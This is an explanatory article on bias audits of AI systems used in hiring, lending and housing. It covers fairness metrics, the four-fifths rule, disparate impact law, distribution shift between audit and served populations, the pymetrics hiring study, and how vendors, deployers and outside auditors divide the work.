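# Bias audits matched to the population a deployed AI system serves

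## What a bias audit measures

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, for example between women and men or between Black and white applicants. Auditors apply it to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment. Usually one organisation, the vendor, builds or sells the system, and another, the deployer, uses it to make or inform decisions. The deployer might be a landlord, lender or hospital. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor and requires one for automated tools used in hiring and promotion.

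People also use the word "audit" for a journalist's outside investigation of a system, or for a company's own checks before release. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes compliance audits, which end in a determination such as a pass or a fail against public criteria, from impact assessments, which end in an open-ended list of risks. An auditor must therefore decide what to measure, and how much difference is too much, before looking at the results.

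A bias audit needs to measure each type of error separately for each group. Overall accuracy pools everyone, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. For example, a system that errs on 5% of the 900 people in a large group and 30% of the 100 people in a small one is still right 92.5% of the time. Measuring accuracy by group would reveal that gap, but it would still combine different types of error. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it and granting one to someone who then defaults each count as one error, though they hurt different people in different ways.

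### The measures, from one table of counts

Suppose a lender's system recommends accepting or refusing each applicant, and the auditor knows who would repay, even among the refused. (Lenders rarely know this, since a refused applicant leaves no repayment record.) Groups A and B have 100 applicants each; 60 in group A would repay, and 40 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay (true positives, TP) | 48 | 32 |
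| Accepted, would not repay (false positives, FP) | 8 | 12 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would not repay (true negatives, TN) | 32 | 48 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains that many common fairness measures are simple summaries of its four counts.

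| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 56% | 44% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 73% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 80% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable output. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here, group B's impact ratio is 44/56, or 0.79. An auditor can compute both figures as soon as the system has produced its outputs, without knowing who repaid.

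The other measures require data on outcomes. The false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the system refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of non-repayers whom it accepts. Positive predictive value is the share of accepted applicants who repay.

A "positive" is whatever the system looks for, even if it is bad for the person concerned. In a loan system, a positive is an acceptance, so an applicant wrongly refused is a false negative. A positive from a system that flags suspected fraud is an accusation, and a person wrongly accused is a false positive. Two audits can therefore report the same "false positive gap" and mean opposite things, so the auditor should first record which output is favourable to the person.

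Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, and it applies to systems that give a probability rather than a yes or no. If a system is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it scores at a 20% chance of repaying should repay. Suppose the lender's system assigns a probability of 80% to everyone it accepts and 20% to everyone it refuses. Over both groups together the scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 100 accepted applicants would repay and 20 of the 100 refused ones would. But accepted applicants repay 86% of the time in group A and 73% in group B, and refused applicants would repay 27% and 14% of the time. The same score therefore understates the prospects of group A and overstates those of group B. An auditor can find this only by comparing predicted and observed frequencies within each group, one band of scores at a time.

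### The four-fifths rule and the play of chance

Group B's impact ratio of 0.79 falls just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, the best-known threshold in the field. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against workplace discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a group.

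The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the four-fifths rule points to adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies called it a rule of thumb for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, and it was never a legal definition of discrimination. Even its standing as guidance is now in doubt, because a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

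An impact ratio doesn't show how many people it is based on. In one EEOC example, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.67, but the EEOC would not find adverse impact from numbers that small without further evidence. In another example, the employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

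For this reason auditors usually pair the ratio with a significance test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups had the same underlying rate. For the lender's table, the standard test for two proportions divides the gap of 0.12 by its standard error of about 0.071 to get 1.70. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, which is more than the conventional 5% threshold. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same two rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.79, but the probability would drop below one in a million.

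A significance test cannot replace the ratio either. In a small sample it will often miss a large, real difference, which is the reason the EEOC gave for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule. In a very large sample it will detect differences too small to matter. This is why, under the EEOC guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

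Such cases arise mainly where nearly everyone passes. The agencies gave the hypothetical example of a rule against hiring people with an arrest record that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold. Yet the rule is two and a half times as likely to disqualify Hispanic people, and the agencies would treat it as having an adverse impact. An auditor of a system with a high acceptance rate should also check the ratio of rejection rates.

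Auditors need not use the 80% threshold outside the guidelines. Singh and colleagues treat an external audit as a test of whether the gap between two groups exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. The tolerance may be zero, or it may be the disparity that existed before the system was deployed, such as the one under a hospital's usual standard of care. The audit assumes that the system is fair and looks for evidence against it. Passing does not show that the system is fair, because the auditor may have had too few records to detect a gap above the tolerance. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might prefer to reverse the test, so that the evidence has to establish that the system is fair.

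### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The lender's system makes both kinds of error at the same rate in both groups. It still gives fewer loans to group B, and an accepted applicant from group B is less likely to repay. A better programmer could not simply remove this conflict, because it follows from the difference in outcome rates, 60% against 40%. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, TPR for the share of repayers the system accepts (one minus the false negative rate) and FPR for the false positive rate. Then:

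selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

positive predictive value = p × TPR / selection rate

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the positive predictive value is about 0.86 (0.48/0.56) when p is 0.6 and about 0.73 (0.32/0.44) when p is 0.4. If two groups differ in p but have the same error rates, their positive predictive values must differ, unless the system never accepts a non-repayer or never accepts a repayer. Their selection rates must also differ, unless TPR equals FPR, in which case its decisions do not distinguish repayers from non-repayers.

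Suppose the lender tries to fix one measure by moving the cut-off score for group B alone. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since separate cut-offs by race may be unlawful. A system of about this quality could plausibly produce the counts below.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal predictive value | Group B, equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 56 | 44 | 28 | 56 |
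| Accepted and would repay | 48 | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 7% | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 73% | 86% | 64% |

A stricter cut-off for group B makes accepted applicants in both groups equally likely to repay, but it refuses 40% of the group B applicants who would repay. Loosening the cut-off instead brings the impact ratio to 1.00 but gives loans to a third of the group B applicants who cannot repay them.

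The auditor has to choose which measure to prioritise, and it is sensible to base that choice on the harm at stake. If the worst harm the system can do is to reject people who should have been accepted, the false negative rate for the favourable output should come first. If wrongly accepting people can ruin them, as an unaffordable loan can, the false positive rate matters as much. If a doctor or loan officer reads the score as a probability and acts on it, poor calibration for one group will mislead them about people in that group.

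The selection rate is the only one of these measures that does not depend on recorded outcomes, which can themselves be products of past discrimination. Critics object that it ignores real differences in outcome, so a system could equalise selection rates across groups by accepting people at random. Both points are right, which is a good reason to report selection rates alongside an error measure, even when only one of the two determines whether the system passes.

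### Intent, impact and the three steps of a legal claim

None of these measures shows why a gap exists. US law separates intentional discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, covers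 the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

An AI system can have a disparate impact by race without taking race as an input, because income, address or work history may act as a proxy for it. Bias audits are therefore mostly relevant to disparate impact, although statistical gaps can also be one piece of evidence of intent to discriminate.

A claim under Title VII proceeds in three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) takes from the statute:

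1. **Disparity.** The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. **Justification.** The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

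The impact ratio and the significance test apply to the first step, and they may not be enough even there, because the complainant has to tie the gap to a specific practice. If a manager overrides half of a hiring system's recommendations, the final hiring rates mix the system's effect with the manager's. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should examine the whole selection process first, then each component if the whole process shows adverse impact. An auditor of an AI system needs the system's own outputs as well as the final decisions.

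The second step requires evidence that the output predicts something the deployer may legitimately care about, such as job performance. The third requires checking whether another model, set of inputs or cut-off would predict about as well with a smaller gap, a comparison that many audits leave out. Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer should look for such alternatives while validating a procedure, and prefer the one with less adverse impact when two are substantially equally valid.

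How much each side must prove is in dispute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in June 2026 that a practice should create liability only where it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under that reading, a statistical gap alone would count for much less than it has under the EEOC's guidelines.

### The people tested and the people served

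Every percentage in the lender's table describes the audit population, the 200 people whose records the audit tests. The served population is everyone about whom the system, as deployed in one place for one use, produces an output that can affect a decision. It includes applicants the system turns down and applicants whose scores a loan officer later overrides.

The two populations often differ for ordinary reasons. A vendor may test its product on records pooled from many customers, or on an old file it happens to hold, while the deployer lends in a single county. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population, such as loan applicants from a lender's area of operation, before they calculate anything. If auditors cannot sample that population, they have to limit their conclusions to the people they did sample.

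The 1978 guidelines allow employers with many applicants to keep impact records for just a sample, provided that the sample is appropriate to the applicant population. They also warn that a special recruiting drive can make a group's applicants unlike its usual ones, so a gap in selection rates may not amount to adverse impact. Because p appears in the formulas above, a change of population can change the measures even if the system stays the same. If a vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.95 on a national file, a lender in one county still has to find out whether its own applicants resemble the people in that file.

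## Why a result from one population may not hold in another

A system that comfortably passes a bias audit on a vendor's national file can clearly fail on a lender's own applicants if Black applicants in the lender's county have lower incomes than those in the file. A difference only in the share of applicants who are Black matters less, because it need not change the impact ratio.

### A group's selection rate is an average over its members

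A system decides on the basis of the characteristics it receives, such as income and debts. Write x for one combination of characteristics, d(x) for the share of people with that combination whom the system approves, and P(x | g) for the share of group g who have it. Then:

selection rate of group g = sum over every x of P(x | g) × d(x)

The system determines the approval rates d(x), so they stay the same wherever a lender uses it, but the shares P(x | g) depend on the population.

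A group's size does not affect the impact ratio. If group B makes up 10% of the vendor's file and 40% of the county's applicants, but each group has the same mix of characteristics in both places, then each group's selection rate is the same in both places, and so is the impact ratio. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, define this kind of difference, in which only the groups' shares differ, as a group distribution shift.

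Overall accuracy also depends on group sizes because it pools everyone. Rates for small groups are imprecise. If a group is missing from the audit data, the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's rate may have the wrong denominator, because the missing group could have had the highest rate. A system trained on data from few members of a group may also make more errors about them.

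Changing the characteristics within groups is different. Suppose a system approves 80% of high-income applicants and 40% of low-income applicants, regardless of group.

| | Vendor's file | County |
|---|---|---|
| Group A in the high-income band | 50% | 75% |
| Group B in the high-income band | 50% | 25% |
| Group A's selection rate | 60% | 70% |
| Group B's selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.71 |

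In the county, group A's rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%, or 70%, and group B's is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%, or 50%. The vendor can truthfully report perfect equality even though the lender falls below the four-fifths threshold. A system with a poor ratio on the vendor's file can also pass in a county where the two groups have similar incomes.

A lender that knows the approval rate in each income band and the local mix of incomes can estimate its own ratio by reweighting the vendor's results. The estimate can still be wrong, because incomes vary within each band. The 80% approval rate for the high-income band is an average, so if group B's high earners in the county are near the bottom of that band, the system may approve fewer than 80% of them.

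### Four types of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between two populations in their characteristics, their outcomes or how the characteristics relate to the outcomes. Each type affects different measures. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of covariate shift and label shift, applied within each group. The last type in the table is usually called concept shift.

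| Type | What differs | What stays the same within each group | Selection rates | Error rates | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shift | Sizes of the groups | Characteristics and outcomes | Same | Same | Same |
| Covariate shift | Mix of characteristics | Chance of the outcome for people with given characteristics | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Characteristics of people with the outcome, and of people without it | Can change | Same | Can change |
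| Concept shift | Chance of the outcome for people with given characteristics | Mix of characteristics | Same | Can change | Can change |

The income example is a covariate shift. A concept shift can occur when a county's main employer is about to close. Applicants have the same incomes and debts as before, so the system approves the same people, and an auditor who looks only at selection rates sees no change in the impact ratio. But more of the approved borrowers will default, and if one group holds most of the jobs at that employer, its false positive rate will rise the most.

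Real populations usually differ in several of these ways at once. Juarez and colleagues illustrate group shift with a loan dataset that overlooks poor neighbourhoods and so contains too few people from racial minorities. The minority applicants in such a dataset would probably also have higher incomes than minority applicants overall, which is a covariate shift. An auditor who finds that the group sizes in a vendor's file don't match the population served should therefore suspect that the characteristics within the groups don't match either.

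### When the outcome becomes more or less common

Under label shift, error rates carry over from one population to another, but the other measures do not. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* for the case where the outcome becomes more or less common by different amounts in different groups. The false negative rate, for example, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. If those people have the same characteristics in both populations, that share stays the same however many of them there are.

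A group's selection rate counts people with and without the outcome, so it can change when their proportions change. Suppose the lender from the earlier example moves to a county where only 30% of group B would repay, instead of 40%. Group B's selection rate drops from 44% to 38% and the impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.68, although the system's error rates have not changed. Asiaee and Aryan also show that a system with equal selection rates in one population will generally lose that equality in a population with different outcome rates. The equality survives if the system cannot tell the two outcomes apart, or if the changes in the groups happen to offset each other.

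Predictive value can vary much more between populations. For example, a system that screens patients for a disease might have a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of people who have the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of people who do not).

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 160 | 40 |
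| Flagged, without the disease | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |

At the first hospital two flags in three are correct, and at the second fewer than one in three are. If the disease is common in one group of the second hospital's patients and rare in another, flags will be correct more often in the group where it is common, even if the vendor found equal predictive values elsewhere.

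Probability scores also become inaccurate when a disease is more or less common in the new population. Asiaee and Aryan give the standard correction, which converts a score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the overall odds of disease in the new population to those in the old. For example, a score of 50% based on a population where 20% have the disease corresponds to only a 17% chance of disease in a population where 5% have it.

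In their tests on artificial data, the gap in error rates between groups stayed near 0.03 while the gap in selection rates grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They built the data so that pure label shift held, so the tests confirm the algebra but don't show that real populations differ in this way. The assumption can easily fail. If a hospital sees patients at an earlier stage of a disease, the symptoms may be milder and the system may miss more cases. An auditor needs some local outcome data to check whether a vendor's error rates still apply.

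### How large the error can be

A group's selection rate can change by no more than the share of the group whose characteristics differ between the two populations, times the largest difference in approval rates between any two sets of characteristics. In the income example, a quarter of each group moved to the other band, and the bands' approval rates differ by 40 percentage points, so each group's rate could change by at most 10 points, and each changed by the full 10.

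Chen and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for several measures of fairness and types of shift. In one common form, the gap in the new population is at most the old gap plus, for each group, the size of its shift times the gap's sensitivity to that shift. The bounds describe the worst case within a set limit on how much each group differs. If that worst case is within the auditor's tolerance, an old result can stand; otherwise the deployer needs a local test. However, setting a credible limit already requires data about the people served.

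Developers can also try to build systems that stay fair when the population changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training a classifier to remain stable as group distributions vary, so that its fairness guarantee does not depend on knowing the deployment population in advance. A deployer would still have to check that its applicants differ from the training population only in ways the guarantee covers.

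Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, prove that an auditor who tests the wrong population can be wrong by as much as the distance between the two populations. They measure this as total variation distance, the smallest share of one population's records that would have to change to make it match the other. Their proof constructs an example:

1. Half the people belong to a protected group, and some people in each group carry a particular flag on their records.
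2. Among people without the flag, the system accepts a random half of each group.
3. Among people with the flag, it accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.
4. In the population the system serves, nobody carries the flag, so both groups have a selection rate of 50%.
5. In the audit population, a share α of each group carries the flag, so the rates differ by α.

If α is 0.2, the auditor measures rates of 60% and 40% and reports a serious disparity that does not exist among the people served. The error is more dangerous if the two populations are swapped, because the auditor then finds no gap while the people served face one of 20 percentage points. The flag could be something as ordinary as having a housing voucher, which might be rare among people in a vendor's file.

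The theorem shows that such an error is possible, though most errors will be smaller than in a constructed example. But the error can also be larger than the distance between the populations. Suppose group B makes up 5% of both populations and only its members differ between them. The populations are then at most 0.05 apart, but group B's selection rate could be completely different in each. A vendor's file can therefore closely match a county overall and still be a poor guide to how the system treats a minority there.

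### Evidence from models moved between states

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tried the experiment on census data. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its selection rates for Californian men and women differed by only 0.01. They then audited it as an outsider might, using data on people from each of the other states in the dataset. The estimated gap was wrong by about 0.13 on average, and an auditor using data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

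They compare the error with a tolerance of 0.2, taken from the four-fifths rule. This understates the problem, because a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 0.2 only if the most selected group has a selection rate of 100%. If its rate is 40%, a gap of 0.08 is enough to reach the threshold, so an error of 0.13 could easily turn a pass into a fail.

Ding, Hardt and colleagues introduced the dataset, known as Folktables, in *Retiring Adult* (2021) and found the same instability for race. They trained models in one state, adjusted them to select racial groups at equal rates there, and tested them in the other states. The gaps in selection rates varied substantially, and a model that selected groups equally in its home state could fail to do so elsewhere.

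Results differ between states partly because their populations differ. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) used 2019 records from the same source. Black people made up about 30% of the sample in Mississippi and 0.4% in Montana, where only 20 Black people remained after the data were cleaned. About 51% of people in the Maryland sample earned more than $50,000, compared with 28% in Mississippi and 12% in Puerto Rico.

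Ghodsi and colleagues trained a simple model in each state and tested it in all the others. These models generally had larger gaps in error rates between white people and other groups than a model trained on the whole country. Even the national model lost accuracy by different amounts for different groups. This suggests that moving between states involves more than label shift, under which error rates would have stayed the same. The results also modestly support training on broad data, though a broadly trained model still needs a local audit.

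Ding and colleagues found that models held up better in later years than in other places. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in selection rates barely changed. However, the economy grew steadily in those years, and a national average can hide changes within states. Chen and colleagues show that models trained on one state's 2014 data could have larger gaps when reused on that state's 2018 data.

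None of the models in these experiments were used to make decisions about people. The experiments show how much results can differ between real populations, but they cannot show how often a deployed system passes an audit in one place and fails in another.

### Pooling can hide a gap or create one

Vendors often combine the records of many customers, which gives them large samples. But the combined result can differ from every individual customer's result. Suppose two landlords use the same screening system and each has 100 applicants from each group.

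| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.63, against group B |
| Site 2 | 40% | 70% | 0.57, against group A |
| Both sites | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Each site fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the groups' approval rates are equal when the sites are combined. An applicant from group B who is turned down at site 1 does not benefit from the group's high approval rate at site 2.

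Pooling data from two sites can also produce a gap between groups that exists at neither site. Suppose site 1 approves 80% of applicants from each group and site 2 approves 40%. If three-quarters of group A but only a quarter of group B apply to site 1, and the rest apply to site 2, the pooled approval rates are 70% for group A and 50% for group B. Such a gap may still deserve attention. If one landlord owns both sites and sets a stricter cut-off where group B mostly applies, the effect will appear only in the combined figures. An auditor should examine the combined figures alongside those for each site, not in place of them.

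### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on pooling comes from hiring, which offers the largest body of data on decisions by a deployed system. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor of screening software. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to request the removal of confidential company information but not to veto the findings.

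Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and the study counted a score below 0.5 as "do not recommend". In high-volume hiring, usually no person considers those applications further.

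#### Two aggregate ratios

Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, and no racial group falls below 0.8. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers, which also pooled positions and employers, had reached the same conclusion.

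The paper also reports an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 for Black applicants, which is calculated differently. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as a microaverage across positions, which appears to mean an average of the ratios at individual positions, with larger positions counting for more. The figures for white applicants support this reading. White applicants have the highest rate in the pooled data, so their pooled ratio is exactly 1.00, but their aggregate ratio is 0.962 because another group has a higher rate at some positions.

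An average of this kind tends to be lower than the pooled ratio, partly because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, even if only by chance. The two figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Both are above 0.8, but readers cannot tell from either how many positions fall below that level.

#### Results by position

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as adverse to a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because some of the many tests would come out significant by chance, they corrected for the number of tests. The last column of the table uses the corrected results.

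| Group | Positions tested | Adverse before correction | Adverse after correction | Group's applications sent to adverse positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. The study left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The adverse positions also drew more than their share of applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

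Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. In computer and mathematical jobs, the aggregate ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns can cancel out in the average.

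Auditing by sex alone would also have missed much of the adverse impact on Black women. Only 1.8% of positions were adverse to women overall, but 8.5% were adverse to Black women, and those positions received 44% of Black women's applications.

The results are striking because pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before a client uses it. They may have arisen because the people in its tests differed from the people who later applied, as in the income example. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed the models, so their study does not establish this. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

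#### Repeated rejection

An auditor can see some harms only by following people across employers. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, and some employers share the same model. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation. At every number of applications, these rates were higher than they would have been if the decisions for each position had been independent.

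Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 models to see what would have happened if the applicants had applied more widely. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But an applicant choosing among related positions would need to apply to 25 of them to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An employer auditing only its own positions could not have found this, which is a good reason to link records across sites even though averaging them is misleading.

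#### Limits of the study

The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based method, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is among current tools that read CVs. Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercount the harm as a result, since they could not test many positions or count many of the people affected. That is plausible for the totals, but the selection rates could be too high or too low, because people who report their race may differ from people who do not.

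The study applies a US standard to a worldwide pool of applicants. Only 16% reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some employers received recommendations in three or five tiers instead of two, and the researchers did not know whom any employer hired.

They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. The results therefore bear on only the first of the three steps in a disparate impact claim, which is showing a disparity.

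### When results from elsewhere can help

Bommasani and colleagues say that relying on the pooled ratio alone is an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the US guidelines, which are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. The text of the guidelines supports them. Under the section reprinted in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), employers are to keep information on adverse impact "for each job".

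Many sites, however, are too small to test alone. A landlord with 40 applicants a year cannot measure an impact ratio with any precision, and would learn more from a thousand similar applicants elsewhere. Under the version of the guidelines published by the US Department of Labor, an employer whose own numbers are too small to be reliable may use evidence from a longer period, or from places that used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances".

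A vendor that reports a pooled figure usually hasn't shown that circumstances at the other sites were similar to the landlord's. To do so, it would need to show that those sites used the same version of the system and cut-off, and that each group's applicants there had much the same characteristics as the landlord's own. It should also report the spread of results across sites. An average ratio of 0.95 is fairly reassuring if every large site falls between 0.90 and 1.00, but much less so if a tenth of them fall below 0.80.

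## Deciding who audits and what the law requires

Often only the vendor has records from many sites, and often only the deployer knows what happened after the system produced its output. The gaps an audit can find therefore depend largely on who carries it out and whose data they use.

### Three ways to arrange an audit

A vendor can test its system on records pooled from its clients. It knows which version each client used, and it can rerun old applications through a changed model to see whether the gap between groups shrinks. But its records often lack the final decisions, as the pymetrics data did.

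A deployer can test its own decisions. It knows its applicants, its cut-off score and how often its staff overrode the system, and in time it learns some outcomes, such as which tenants paid their rent. It rarely has access to the model, so it may find a gap between groups but be unable to find the cause.

An outside auditor can work with either party's data, so hiring one makes an audit more independent but doesn't make the data more representative of the people served. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the auditor checks tests that the organisation ran itself. Verification is more efficient for organisations with their own audit teams, but it offers less protection against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only verifies a vendor's tests on a national dataset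 also inherits the dataset's flaws.

| | Vendor, on pooled client data | Deployer, on its own decisions | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs and outputs from many sites | Local applicants, cut-offs, overrides and some outcomes | Whatever the client supplies or the law requires |
| Access to the model | Full | Usually outputs only | Anything from none to full |
| Likely to miss | A gap at one site, and the effect of staff decisions | Gaps in small groups, and repeated rejection across deployers | Anything in records the client withholds |
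| Usually pays | Vendor | Deployer | The organisation under audit |

The deployer makes the decision, so it is the usual defendant under US discrimination law, whoever did the audit. Vendors face less legal risk, but they can still be sued. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a discrimination case against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that a vendor can act as an employer's agent.

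An auditor paid by the client it audits has a conflict of interest, because it wants to be hired again. The *Framework* accepts such fees if there are strict safeguards, as in financial auditing. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of auditors.

Auditors disagree about how independent they need to be from the companies they audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts working under New York City's law. Some saw no problem in also advising the companies they audited. Others thought that an auditor should only assess, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to audit clients. One auditor said that working closely with clients had improved their data, which made a better audit possible.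 A deployer can get that benefit by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to test the system.

### Pooled data or local data

One argument for pooling is cost, since one audit can serve hundreds of clients. Pooling also produces larger samples, which matter most for small groups. If 1% of applicants belong to a group, an employer with 2,000 applicants has about 20 of them, while fifty such employers together have about 1,000. Pooled data can also help a deployer that has never used the system and so has no decisions of its own to test.

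The case for local data is that only a local audit tests the people the deployer serves, under the cut-off it uses. A small client's gap can disappear in pooled data even if no other client has an opposite gap to cancel it. Suppose a vendor pools 100,000 applicants, half from each of two groups, and every client but one selects 50% of each group. The remaining client has 1,000 of these applicants, also split equally, and selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Its impact ratio is 0.60, but the pool's ratio is above 0.99.

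It makes sense for both the vendor and the deployer to run audits and divide the work. The vendor should test each version on data pooled across clients, report how much results vary between them, and give each client the inputs and outputs for its own applicants. The deployer should record its cut-offs, overrides and outcomes, and test its own decisions as far as its number of applicants allows.

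The deployer should write these duties into the contract before it buys the system. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to release data, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and clients had blocked access to the records an audit needed. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying with New York's law.

### What Local Law 144 requires

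New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers hiring and promotion tools, is the best-documented case of a mandatory bias audit. The audit must test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details. Employers may use a tool only if it was audited within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results on their websites.

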